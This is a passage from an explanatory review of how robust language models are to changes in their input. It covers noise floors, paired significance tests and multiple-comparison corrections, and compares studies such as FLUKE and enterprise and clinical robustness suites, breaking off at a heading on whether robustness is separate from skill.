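The text added in the main experiment was about 10,000 tokens of random letter strings, such as "nwz grfogdm qzdk". Users are unlikely to send nonsense, but it contains no hints or plausible distractions. Zhang and colleagues made ten such texts and placed them before questions from four datasets: 500 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects from MMLU-Pro, 190 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, 500 very difficult expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and 500 short factual questions from SimpleQA. They tested eight models with step-by-step reasoning switched off or, where that was impossible, set to its lowest level. Each model answered each question 20 times without the nonsense and 20 times with it, twice with each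 text. Another model, gpt-5.4-mini, graded the answers.

Even with 20 answers per question, scores vary a lot by chance. If a model gets a question right half the time, its accuracy will differ by about 12.5 percentage points, on average, between two batches of 20 answers to the same prompt. Instability uses the absolute value of each difference, so these chance differences do not cancel out. Chance affects worst-tail degradation even more, because that measure selects the questions with the largest apparent losses, including those where the model was unlucky.

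Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise floor with a bootstrap, which resamples existing data. For each question, they drew answers at random from the 20 given without nonsense and sorted them into a simulated baseline and ten simulated nonsense conditions. Since all of these answers came from the same condition, any difference between the groups was due to chance. The researchers calculated both measures on the simulated data, repeated the process 1,000 times, and subtracted the average from the observed result. On MMLU-Pro, for example, gpt-5.4 had an observed instability of 6.7% and a noise floor of 2.1%, which leaves 4.6%. For gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, the noise floor accounted for 5.3 of the 6.6 points observed.

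The table gives the change in average accuracy in points, and the two measures in per cent after subtracting the noise floor.

| Model | MMLU-Pro: change | Instability | Worst tail | GPQA: change | Instability | Worst tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| gpt-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
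| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 | +0.6 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 | −2.1 | 1.2 | 8.5 |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

Average accuracy changed by less than one point in 21 of the 32 combinations of model and dataset. Instability reached 13.6% for gemini-3.1-flash-lite on GPQA, but the change was also visible in the model's average accuracy, which rose by 8.5 points. The average hid more for Mistral Large 3 on SimpleQA. Its accuracy fell by only 1.8 points, but its instability was 9.6%, and its success rate on the worst-hit tenth of questions fell by 51.6 points.

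The highest worst-tail degradation, 53.2% for Mistral on GPQA, comes from only 19 questions. Before the noise correction it was 65.3%, with a 95% interval from 49.1% to 79.1%. To check the correction, Zhang and colleagues used half of the answers to choose the worst questions and the other half to measure the loss on them, so that bad luck in the first half could not inflate the result. This method gave a slightly higher figure than the bootstrap correction in 31 of the 32 combinations, so the large losses are not a product of picking unlucky questions.

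gpt-5.5 was the most consistently stable of the models that ran without reasoning. Its average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any dataset, its instability was at most 4.9%, and its worst-tail degradation was at most 12.2%.

A model can also look stable because it has few correct answers to lose (a floor effect). On Humanity's Last Exam, gpt-4.1 had an instability of only 1.0% and a worst-tail degradation of 5.4%, but its baseline accuracy was 3.8%. Low instability or degradation is stronger evidence of robustness when baseline accuracy is reasonably high. For example, gpt-5.5 scored 50.0% on SimpleQA with an instability of 2.4%.

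### Which questions change

The nonsense affected different questions in different models. The changes had an average correlation of 0.00 between pairs of models on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. Noise would weaken a correlation, so Zhang and colleagues also split each model's answers in half and compared the changes in the two halves. On MMLU-Pro, these correlated at 0.73 on average. Each model therefore has its own fairly stable set of vulnerable questions, and a tester can't find them by testing a different model.

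The nonsense made some of gpt-5.4's answers worse and others better. Asked which team came second in Group C of the 2018–19 Champions League, it correctly answered Liverpool without the nonsense and wrongly answered Napoli with it. Asked which of several vowels has no vertical axis of symmetry, it chose Z, which isn't a vowel, without the nonsense and correctly chose E with it. Accuracy tended to change more on questions that the model sometimes got wrong anyway, but this didn't predict whether it would rise or fall. Ambiguous wording did not predict the changes at all.

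Random web pages, random tokens and earlier unrelated questions also caused instability in gpt-5.4, and as few as ten tokens of nonsense had a noticeable effect. When Zhang and colleagues told gpt-4.1 to think step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3% to 1.3% and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7% to 6.4%. The main experiment kept reasoning to a minimum, so its figures probably overstate the problem for models used with reasoning switched on.

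Training a model to follow instructions and hold conversations may make it less stable. Zhang and colleagues compared two small models before and after this training. In Google's gemma-4-12B, worst-tail degradation rose from 24.5% to 40.7%, although accuracy also rose, from 58.5% to 78.5%. In Qwen3.5-9B, worst-tail degradation rose from 13.7% to 21.3%, with little change in accuracy. The researchers read the probability of the correct option directly from these models, so the differences do not come from random sampling of answers.

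### A single cell of 100 pairs

Few benchmarks collect 40 answers to every question. A more typical cell might have 100 pairs, with one answer to each version. Suppose that the model loses 12 items and gains 4, so the drop is 8 points. The usual formula for the uncertainty in a paired difference, which *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) applies to tests of the same size, gives a standard error of

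SE = √[(b + c) − (b − c)²/n]/n = √(16 − 0.64)/100 = 0.039,

or 3.9 points. The approximate 95% interval is the drop plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which runs from 0.3 to 15.7 points. The data are therefore compatible with almost no effect and with one twice as large as the observed drop.

The interval would be even wider without pairing. If accuracy fell from 80% to 72% on two separate sets of 100 questions, the interval for the drop would run from about −4 to 20 points, because one set might be harder than the other. Giving the model the same questions twice rules out that possibility.

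McNemar's test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4. It uses only the 16 items whose correctness changed. If the edit made no difference to accuracy, each of these items would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and the probability of 12 or more losses would be 3.8%. Doubling this to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.08. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if p is below 0.05, so this drop isn't significant, even though the approximate interval excludes zero.

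The disagreement arises partly because the exact version of the test is too cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated its false-alarm rate in 9,595 scenarios where there was no real difference, with 10 to 100 pairs. The rate should have been close to 5% but averaged 2.0%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the exact split observed:

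mid-p = p − C(16, 12)/2¹⁶ = 0.077 − 0.028 = 0.049.

Here C(16, 12) is the number of ways to choose 12 items from 16. The mid-p test's false-alarm rate averaged 3.5% and did not exceed 5% in any scenario.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends the mid-p test for cells with fewer than 100 items, after simulating many alternatives. For the interval, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price method, which adds one to each of b and c and two to n before applying much the same formula. In the example, it gives −0.2 to 15.9 points. The mid-p test result is just significant by the conventional threshold, but the Bonett–Price interval just includes zero. It would be unwise to draw a firm conclusion from either. The interval is more informative because it shows that the cell's data are consistent with both a harmless edit and a seriously damaging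 one.

Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals in cells this small. In the simulations with paired right-or-wrong answers, no bootstrap method produced intervals that contained the true difference as often as they should have, even with 100 items. Popular tools may still report bootstrap intervals. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, attaches one to each of its paired tests.

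### Comparing an edit with no edit, and with a harmless one

A flip rate needs a different check, because verdicts can change between runs even when the input doesn't. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes a set of 18 flawed items that a model should reject. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rejected nine of them on the first run and eight on an identical second run. The totals were almost the same, but the verdicts differed on seven of the 18 items, a flip rate of 39%.

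The noise floor also varies between models, and accounting for it can reverse their order. In the portrait study, changing the examples altered 6.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers and 11.4% of gpt-5.5's, so Claude appears less sensitive to the examples. But Claude's flip rate with new examples was at least 3.4 times its rate when the original prompt was rerun unchanged, while gpt-5.5's was at most 1.3 times. Most of gpt-5.5's flips would probably have occurred anyway, and the new examples themselves had more effect on Claude. The rerun took place 15 days later, so changes the companies made to their services in the meantime could have contributed to the noise.

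Rerunning the original shows whether an edit had any effect, but not whether the effect was due to the feature the tester meant to change. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer to 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing one sentence without changing the gender changed 14.1% of the answers. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% rate does not by itself show gender bias.

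Yang and colleagues then reanalysed an earlier study of medical advice. Their reanalysis covered 24 combinations of four kinds of edit, three decisions and two Llama models. In 14 combinations, the edit had more effect than repeated sampling of the unchanged prompt, but in 12 of those 14 it did not have significantly more effect than a paraphrase.

The control paraphrase has to change about as much text as the edit under study. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of tokens changed by a paraphrase from 5% to 60%, the flip rate for one decision rose from 6% to 14%. A one-word edit would therefore look harmless compared with a thorough paraphrase. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) uses smaller controls, such as replacing "said" with "stated" or "Monday" with "Tuesday".

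This comparison can also miss real effects. A paraphrase may accidentally change the meaning, which raises the flip rate that the edit has to exceed, and the medical reanalysis used only 100 patient descriptions. The method did detect an obvious effect when the question was "Is this patient male?" Swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller Llama model's answers, 84 percentage points more than a paraphrase did.

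A tester can show that misspelt text makes a model less accurate without using the paraphrase, as long as accuracy falls by more than chance would explain. To claim that the model has a particular problem with spelling, the tester also has to show that other edits of similar size, such as the paraphrase, reduce accuracy less.

### Several hundred cells

A table with ten tasks, ten input types and three models has 300 cells. If the edits had no effect and each test had a 5% false-alarm rate, about 15 cells (300 × 0.05) would still show a statistically significant change. A reader who looked only at the most striking cells would see these as weaknesses and could probably invent a plausible explanation for each.

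These false alarms tend to come in groups. All the cells for one model and task share a baseline, so if the model was lucky on the original questions, its score will appear to drop under every input type in that row. Because a row of moderate drops may come from one lucky baseline, it is weaker evidence of a weakness than the same number of independent drops. Running the original questions several times would help to reveal a lucky baseline.

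The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. It limits the chance of any false alarm in the whole table to 5%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulates four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Comparing every pair of models without correction produced at least one false difference in 19.2% of runs, and the Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4.2%. In real results from six models on 1,497 questions, five of the 15 differences between pairs were significant before correction and three after.

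The correction is very strict in a large table. With 300 cells, the threshold is 0.05/300, or about 0.00017. In a cell where 16 items changed, a split of 15 losses to 1 gain has an exact p-value of 0.0005 and would not meet the threshold. Only 16 losses and no gains would meet it. A table with small cells and a strict correction will therefore miss many real weaknesses.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it accepts, rather than the chance of having any, as *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) explains. The tester puts the m p-values in order from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

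p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 × k/m.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applied a correction for multiple testing to all 166 of its tests, and 77 results were significant. On average, at most 5% of the significant results should be false positives, which is about four of the 77, but the correction can't identify which ones.

A diagnostic benchmark is meant to find weaknesses worth investigating, so a few false leads may be acceptable if the tester checks them afterwards with new questions. The largest drops in a table are partly due to bad luck, for the same reason that worst-tail degradation has a noise floor, and reanalyzing the same answers would repeat the bad luck. A tester with a specific suspicion can also name the cells of interest before seeing any results, and then correct only for that smaller number of tests.

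### More answers, more questions, or pooled cells

Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that, when both models answer the same questions, this randomness usually contributes more uncertainty than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems would have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem. Pairing the results by problem reduces this to about 8 points, and also averaging over many answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. The same reasoning applies to a drop in one model's score between two versions of a question, although Wang compared different models.

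To learn how the model would do on other questions of the same kind, the tester needs more questions, not more answers to the same ones. If the 100 questions in a cell happen to be unusually sensitive to typos, repeated sampling will only measure that sensitivity more precisely. The interval narrows with the square root of the number of questions, so if the earlier cell had 400 pairs and the same proportions of losses and gains, its interval would run from about 4 to 12 points instead of 0 to 16.

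Five misspelt versions of each of 100 problems make 500 test items, but these shouldn't be counted as 500 separate questions, because if a problem is difficult, all five versions are likely to be difficult too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions, with all their paraphrases, when it estimates uncertainty. Ignoring this grouping can make results look much more certain than they are. In simulations by Mandujano Reyes with 8 to 24 related questions per group, the correct standard error for a model's average score was 1.4 to 2.1 times the naive one.

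Pooling combines cells that should behave alike, such as typos at neighbouring severity levels or on several extraction tasks. If no question appears in more than one cell, pooling four cells of 100 questions gives about the same precision as one cell of 400. But pooling can also hide the contrast the benchmark was meant to find. In the invented table at the start, pooling Model A's two tasks would turn a 34-point drop on misspelt names and a 2-point drop on misspelt sums into a single 18-point drop.

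A single statistical model fitted to all the results can use the information they share without merging the cells. Mandujano Reyes uses a mixed-effects model, which estimates how good each language model is while allowing for the difficulty of each question and subject. Leaving out the term for individual questions raised the standard error of the differences between models from 1.30 to 1.57 points, because the analysis no longer took into account that every model had answered the same questions. Adding terms for input type and for each combination of task and input type would extend the method to a diagnostic table, but each cell would still need enough questions to estimate its combination.

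## Does the same change in input harm every task?

An edit that causes many errors on one task may have no effect on another, so testers need to try it on several tasks with the same models. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 kinds of edit on six tasks, and a later revision added GPT-5. Rewriting a sentence in the passive voice changed whether a model was right on 26.2% of questions about pronouns, but on only 2.6% of maths problems.

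### How FLUKE makes its test items

The smallest edits alter spelling, capital letters or punctuation. Two others replace a word with one that has a prefix or suffix ("killed" with "assassinated") or with a compound ("new" with "brand-new"). Three change the structure of a sentence by making it passive, swapping two people's roles, or adding a word joined by "and" or "or". Four affect meaning or argument by substituting a related or invented word, negating a statement, changing a linking word such as "because", or adding a word that expresses an opinion. Two rewrite the whole text in casual English or in Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore. The last three use old-fashioned words, bring in names and places from regions that training data probably covers poorly, or change the text's length.

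Four of the tasks have a fixed set of possible answers or labels: extracting names, working out whom a pronoun refers to, spotting contradictions in a dialogue, and rating the sentiment of film reviews. The fifth is GSM8K, the set of school maths problems that Golsefid and Mirzadeh also used. The sixth is IFEval, a set of writing requests with conditions that a program can check, such as the number of bullet points.

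GPT-4o wrote the edited texts. The researchers then measured the edit distance between each original and its edited version. Edit distance is the number of single characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other, so misspelling "everyone" as "evryone" gives a distance of 1. The researchers discarded any text that had changed more than the edit required, because GPT-4o might have rewritten something else.

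For the four tasks with fixed labels, paid annotators checked the surviving texts in two stages. They first judged whether GPT-4o had made the intended edit and whether the result was fluent. Casual rewrites passed 93% of the time, but replacements involving prefixes and suffixes passed only 50%. In the second stage, annotators did the task themselves on the edited text, without seeing the original answer, to check whether the edit had changed the correct answer. The researchers dropped an item if the annotators could not settle on an answer.

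The researchers checked the maths and instruction-following tasks less thoroughly. They kept only the 13 edits that had passed most reliably, skipped the first stage, and did the second stage themselves. For example, they rejected a problem about counting blue birds because GPT-4o had changed some of them to "sprat birds", which made it unclear whether those birds were blue. Each combination of task and edit ended up with about 100 pairs.

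Otmakhova and colleagues also evaluated GPT-4o on the test it had helped to write. They found no link between how well it produced each kind of edit and how well it handled that edit. For example, it was good at writing Singlish, but Singlish changed the correctness of 24.5% of its answers about pronouns.

### Results by task

The table gives flip rates in per cent for six of the edits, averaged over models.

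| Edit | Names | Pronouns | Contradictions | Sentiment | Maths | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 7.4 | 24.4 | 30.0 | 19.1 | 12.8 | 23.2 |
| Active to passive voice | 7.7 | 26.2 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Capitalisation | 11.5 | 7.6 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 9.1 |
| Spelling | 5.0 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| Opinion word added | 5.4 | 6.6 | 7.4 | 14.1 | 0.6 | 7.1 |
| Unfamiliar names and places | 25.8 | 8.2 | 12.4 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 10.8 |

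The columns are not perfectly comparable. The first four average over eight models, three of which (BERT, GPT-2 and T5) are small older models that the researchers trained on each task. Maths and instruction following include only the five large models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1). The figures for names give the average change in F1, a score that falls when a model misses a name or lists a wrong one, rather than a strict flip rate, so 7.7 could reflect small changes on many texts.

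The main contrasts hold despite these differences. For the five large models alone, the passive voice still flips 19.6% of the pronoun answers. An estimate from a cell of 100 pairs is imprecise, but the gap between pronouns and maths is too wide to be due to chance. For GPT-4o, the 95% interval runs from 18.5% to 36.0% on pronouns and from 0.6% to 7.0% on maths.

A likely reason, which the experiment doesn't test, is that the passive reverses the order of the two people a pronoun could refer to. "The sniper shot the terrorist because he was a bad guy" becomes "The terrorist was shot by the sniper because he was a bad guy". The pronoun still refers to the terrorist, but a model that relies partly on which person comes first, or on which is the subject, may change its answer. In most maths problems, the same edit leaves the numbers and their relations easy to find.

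Capital letters help identify names in a text, but they usually matter little in a maths problem. The capital B in "Battlefield 3" is partly what marks it as a title, whereas "battlefield 3" could be an ordinary noun followed by a number. Changing the capitals therefore removes some of the information that name extraction depends on, even though the words stay the same.

Some instruction-following prompts tell the model to answer entirely in capitals or to use none, and Otmakhova and colleagues found that models often confused these rules with the capitalisation of the prompt itself. When the researchers warned GPT-5 which edit they had made, it also sometimes treated the warning as another instruction. Across the six tasks, the warnings made no consistent difference to its robustness.

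An average over tasks can easily hide differences between them. *FLUKE*'s summary gives capitalisation an overall flip rate of 2.7%, but that figure matches an average over only contradictions, sentiment and maths, the three tasks where capitalisation matters least. The average over all six tasks is 6.0%. The paper's broader claim, that fluent rewriting disrupts models more than corrupted text does, is better supported. Over all six tasks, the passive voice and Singlish each have an average flip rate of about 10%, compared with about 4% for spelling and for punctuation.

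### Negation can change the right answer

Negation has the highest flip rate in four of the six columns, but it often changes the correct answer, so it doesn't always test invariance. One maths problem describes a class of 12 boys and 12 girls in which a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are on a school team, and asks how many pupils are not. The answer is 17. In the edited version, those same fractions are *not* on the team, so the answer is 7. A model that answers 17 both times is consistent, but its second answer is wrong because it missed the added "not".

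*FLUKE* scores this correctly because it compares each response with the right answer to the version of the question the model was given. If the right answer changes from 17 to 7, a model counts as having flipped if it stays at 17, but not if it moves to 7. But the flip rate for negation combines two different faults, because only some of the edits change the right answer. The annotators found that negation changed the correct label for 53% of the sentiment items, 49% of the pronoun items and 41% of the dialogues. On the other items, a flip means that the model's correctness changed even though the right answer did not. Reporting the two groups separately would show whether models are ignoring negation or overreacting to it.

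Otmakhova and colleagues interpret the maths errors as a sign of memorisation, since these models had probably seen GSM8K. This is plausible when a model gives the old answer, but the flip rate does not show which wrong answer it gave. Some edited items may also be harder than the originals. One writing request originally allowed fewer than ten words in capitals, and the negated version required more than ten. A model can meet the original limit by using very few capitals, but it has to keep a rough count to meet the new requirement.

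Name extraction is the exception. Adding "not" to a sentence rarely changes which words are names, and the task's score for negation is slightly below its average across all edits.

### A flip can be an improvement

The largest figure in the names column, 25.8, is for unfamiliar names and places. In most cases, the models found these names easier to identify than the originals, so the figure doesn't show that models struggle with names from outside the English-speaking world. Otmakhova and colleagues count these improvements as flips because, they argue, a model that improves after such an edit was depending on the wording. That is a reasonable definition of instability, but their tables don't separate gains from losses.

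The labels are also less certain here. Replacing the names meant relabelling every item, and a majority of annotators agreed on the labels for only 59% of them, so some of the apparent change may come from the new labels.

Some answers would probably have flipped without an edit. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 ran with more randomness in their responses than the other large models, and the published tables include no rerun of the unchanged items. DeepSeek's score on names changed by at least 8.2 points under every edit, including adding or removing linking words, while Llama's smallest change was 1.0 point. The researchers conclude that models trained to reason step by step are less robust on this task, but greater random variation could explain much of the difference.

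### Forty points lost, or more robust than expected

Other recent studies seem to disagree about how much harm ordinary edits do. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications* (Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues, 2026) reports that minor changes reduced performance by up to 40 percentage points. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026) describes models as more robust than expected, with stable or better results in 151 of 270 conditions. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) reports that typos lowered accuracy steadily on one set of questions and had no clear effect on another.

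Much of the disagreement comes from scoring. Bogavelli and colleagues, who work at the software company ServiceNow, tested 11 models on summaries of support cases, summaries of support chats, questions about documents, and extraction of details into a form. They started from 420 invented IT problems. A judge model, GPT-4.1, compared the responses to the original and the altered prompt. If the content differed, the researchers scored both responses for quality, using GPT-4.1 again for everything except form-filling. Their overall score is

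score = 1 − (content delta × quality delta),

where the content delta is the share of pairs whose content differed, and the quality delta is the share of those pairs in which any quality rating changed. Suppose that the content differs in 50 of 100 pairs and a rating changes in 15 of those 50. The score is 1 − (0.5 × 0.3), or 85%.

Multiplying the two shares gives the proportion of all pairs in which both the content and a quality rating changed. The direction of the change doesn't matter, so a better summary lowers the score as much as a worse one. The 40-point loss appears to be that of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, when the material was in one language and the answer had to be in another. Its score fell from 92.8% on identical prompts to 53.4%, which means a rating changed in about 47% of pairs instead of 7%. This is a serious inconsistency, but it doesn't mean that accuracy fell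 by 40 points.

The suite measures its noise floor by sending each model the same prompt twice. The table gives the scores averaged over all 11 models and the scores for GPT-5.2, the highest-scoring model.

| Change | All models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (same prompt twice) | 94.3 | 93.3 |
| Spelling, punctuation, tone and wording | 85.5 | 90.7 |
| Required output format | 84.0 | 91.3 |
| Material in one language, answer in another | 82.1 | 90.6 |
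| Whole exchange in another language | 79.2 | 89.1 |
| Order of the parts of the prompt | 76.3 | 91.2 |

GPT-5.2 lost between 2.0 and 4.2 points, so the headline figure says little about the best model in the suite.

The main results combine the four tasks, so they can't show whether a change in input that spoils a summary also spoils form-filling. Separate scores for each task would still need to be compared with care, because the judge rates answers about documents on five qualities and summaries on two. A change in any one rating counts, so answers about documents have more chances to be counted as changed.

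Joshi's classification is much more lenient. Joshi counts a result as stable if the score falls by less than 5% of its original value, so a model that drops from 80% to 76.1% is stable. Kostić, Fallon and their co-authors, whose experiment appears below, treat smaller drops as statistically significant evidence of sensitivity.

The 270 conditions come from only 72 experiments, which cover three kinds of damage (typos, words replaced by others that sound alike, and deleted words) at three levels of severity for eight combinations of model and task. Joshi reaches 270 by counting three or four measures, such as accuracy and F1, for each experiment. When Joshi counts each experiment once, 40 of the 72 are stable or better, which is nearly the same share, but the share that improved falls from 14% to 7%.

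One of the examples of improvement is doubtful. A model classified a medical abstract about gallbladder cancer as "Neoplasm", the medical term for a tumour, when the answer key said "Digestive System Disease". When typos damaged the words "carcinoma" and "cancer", the model chose the expected label. Both labels fit the abstract, and the model matched the key only after losing evidence for the other one, so the example gives little reason to think that typos helped it understand the text.

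### The same name for edits of different strength

Joshi's study makes the heaviest edits but seems the most reassuring, so heavier edits can't explain why its results differ from the others. *FLUKE* usually makes one small change to a text, while Joshi's highest level deletes half the words. Deletion did by far the most damage. Only 8 of its 24 experiments were stable and none improved, compared with 32 of 48 that were stable or better for typos and sound-alike words. But the answer may depend on a deleted word. One altered question asks about a patient's "scleral" where the original had "scleral icterus", a yellowing of the eyes, and a worse answer may be the best a model can give to that question.

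The size of the effect can also vary between tasks within one experiment. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, on finding answers in Wikipedia passages, and on open clinical questions. A language model replaced words with synonyms throughout each item. Accuracy on MMLU fell by an average of 7.7 points. On the Wikipedia passages, the share of answers that matched the key exactly fell by about 4.2 points, and on the clinical questions the average loss was about 1.3 points out of 50.

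At least part of the larger drop on MMLU, which looks like a strong effect of task, may come from damaged questions. The researchers protected the words of the correct answer from synonym changes in the Wikipedia passages, but the language model could rewrite the answer options in MMLU. One question asks for an approach connected with the psychologist Abraham Maslow. The model changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of Maslow's theory, to "Ladder of necessities", despite instructions to leave technical terms alone. A student who knew the theory by name would also find the altered question harder.

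*LANTERN* has a similar problem when it compares multiple choice with instruction following. For multiple choice, Kodavali and Singh misspelt 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in each question. For instruction following, they changed the requirements themselves, for example by asking for four different responses instead of two. The average loss of 2.85% on instruction following therefore measures the effect of changed requirements and can't be compared with the losses from typos.

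The researchers also altered the answer options. The largest losses in accuracy came from replacing the correct option with "None of these", which makes that phrase the right answer. This edit makes the question harder as well as changing its wording, because a model has to reject every other option. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on short stories, accuracy rose instead. The researchers noticed that when a question had only two or three options, models tended to choose "None of these" regardless of the other options, and this edit makes that choice correct.

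### Comparisons within one study

The best evidence that the task matters comes from comparisons that keep the models, the scoring and the strength of the edit the same. Joshi's results meet most of these conditions. Typos did more harm than sound-alike words when models rated sentiment or classified medical abstracts, but sound-alike words did more harm when models answered questions about a medical note. If one kind of edit were always more severe, it should have done more harm on all three tasks.

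The proportion of results that were stable or improved also differed, at 40% for sentiment, 66% for medical abstracts and 69% for questions about notes. Sentiment accounted for 12 of the 15 cases in which a score fell by more than half. Its texts were tweets, which are usually much shorter than abstracts or medical notes, so length is another possible explanation. A long text is more likely to repeat the information that an edit destroys.

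Kostić and colleagues also found a reversal. They changed sentence structure but kept the words, for example by turning active sentences into passive ones. Unlike synonyms, these edits did more harm on the Wikipedia passages (about 2.7 points) than on MMLU (1.6 points). This is weaker evidence than *FLUKE*'s result for the passive voice, because the gap is small and the two tasks use different scores. Still, the reversal is hard to explain if one task is simply more fragile than the other.

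How edits combine also seems to depend on the task. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) applies typos and features of second-language English separately and together. On tasks with a fixed answer, the combined loss was often smaller than the sum of the separate losses, perhaps because both edits made the model miss some of the same questions. On open-ended tasks the pattern was less regular, and the combined loss was sometimes larger than the sum. A tester who added up the losses from each edit could therefore overestimate the combined loss on an exam and underestimate it on a writing task.

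### Which models the results describe

Differences between models also explain some of the disagreement. Kodavali and Singh tested 12 open models, none with more than 14 billion parameters. Typos lowered every model's score on MMLU, by as much as 10.6% for Phi-3.5-mini. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy moved slightly in both directions. Kodavali and Singh suggest that the difficulty of the questions outweighed the typos. A floor effect is also possible with models this small. On MuSR, Phi-4 lost 9.8%, while Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models, improved slightly, perhaps also because its baseline was low.

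Models of the same size can also differ greatly. In the enterprise suite, Ministral 3 8B scored 89.4% overall and Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.5%. Ministral scored 96.3% when told to write Markdown, a simple way of marking up text, but 58.0% when told to write YAML, a format for structured data. Gemma 3 12B produced no valid output in XML, another format for structured data. Testing only Markdown would have missed both failures.

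*FLUKE* compares three sizes of Llama 3.1 on maths. Going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters reduced the flip rate from 10% to 2% for spelling edits, and from 12% to 2% for added words joined by "and" or "or". For negation, the rate fell only from 22% to 17%, and the 405-billion-parameter model was no better, at 18%. Size therefore helped more with spelling edits and added words, which a reader could ignore, than with negation, which often requires a different answer.

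GPT-5, the newest model in *FLUKE*, shows a similar pattern. Changing the input to the passive voice flipped 9.5% of its answers about pronouns but only 1% of its answers to maths problems. For GPT-4o, the pronoun figure was 26.3%. Negation still flipped 22.4% of GPT-5's pronoun answers and 23.0% of its instruction-following results, almost the same as for the older models.

No published results appear to compare the same edits across several kinds of task for models released in late 2026. The newest model in the enterprise suite is GPT-5.2, from December 2025. *Brittlebench* tests models up to a similar generation, and under some edits Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as open models. Current models may well make fewer of these errors, as GPT-5 did with the passive voice, but nobody has shown that their remaining errors are spread evenly across tasks.

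## Is robustness separate from skill at the task?

*FLUKE* shows that an edit that disrupts one task may barely affect another. One possible reason is that a model gives unstable answers only where it is weak at the task, in which case its robustness should improve along with its skill. Alternatively, coping with varied input could be a separate ability, in which two equally accurate models can differ. If robustness comes with skill, a high score on ordinary questions is good evidence of robustness; otherwise, even a very accurate model needs its own robustness test. In 2026, two research groups reached opposite conclusions about whether robustness comes with skill.

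### The case that robustness follows skill

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that if a question is easy enough for a model, it stays easy however it is presented. They tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. The models averaged 97% on the easiest dataset, IMDB, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, and 45% on the hardest, GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions.

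Each model answered every question in 24 configurations, which combined two wordings of the prompt, two or four worked examples, two temperatures (settings for how random a model's output is) and three noise conditions. The first noise condition left the prompt unchanged, the second replaced its spaces with a different character such as a tab, and the third added a random string to each end. A model counted as consistent on a question only if all 24 answers agreed.

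Across the 54 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy accounted for 92.4% of the variance in consistency. Each additional point of accuracy came with about 1.05 more points of consistency. The pattern was similar in ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables, where models mostly write their answers instead of choosing from a list. On WikiTableQuestions, one of its easiest datasets, most models scored between 80% and 90%, with robustness of roughly 75%. On FinQA, they typically scored around 40%, with robustness of around 50%.

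The kinds of perturbation also seemed interchangeable. None of the choices that made up the 24 configurations explained more than about 0.5% of the variation in whether answers were correct, so Ashury-Tahan and colleagues describe the perturbations as arbitrary noise. They suggest that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness, because it will probably improve as models master more tasks.

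*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) reports that, across 132,000 prompt variations, prompts that produced better average performance were also more stable when their style changed. But it compares prompts rather than models, so it can't show whether two equally skilled models are equally robust.

### The case that robustness is a separate property

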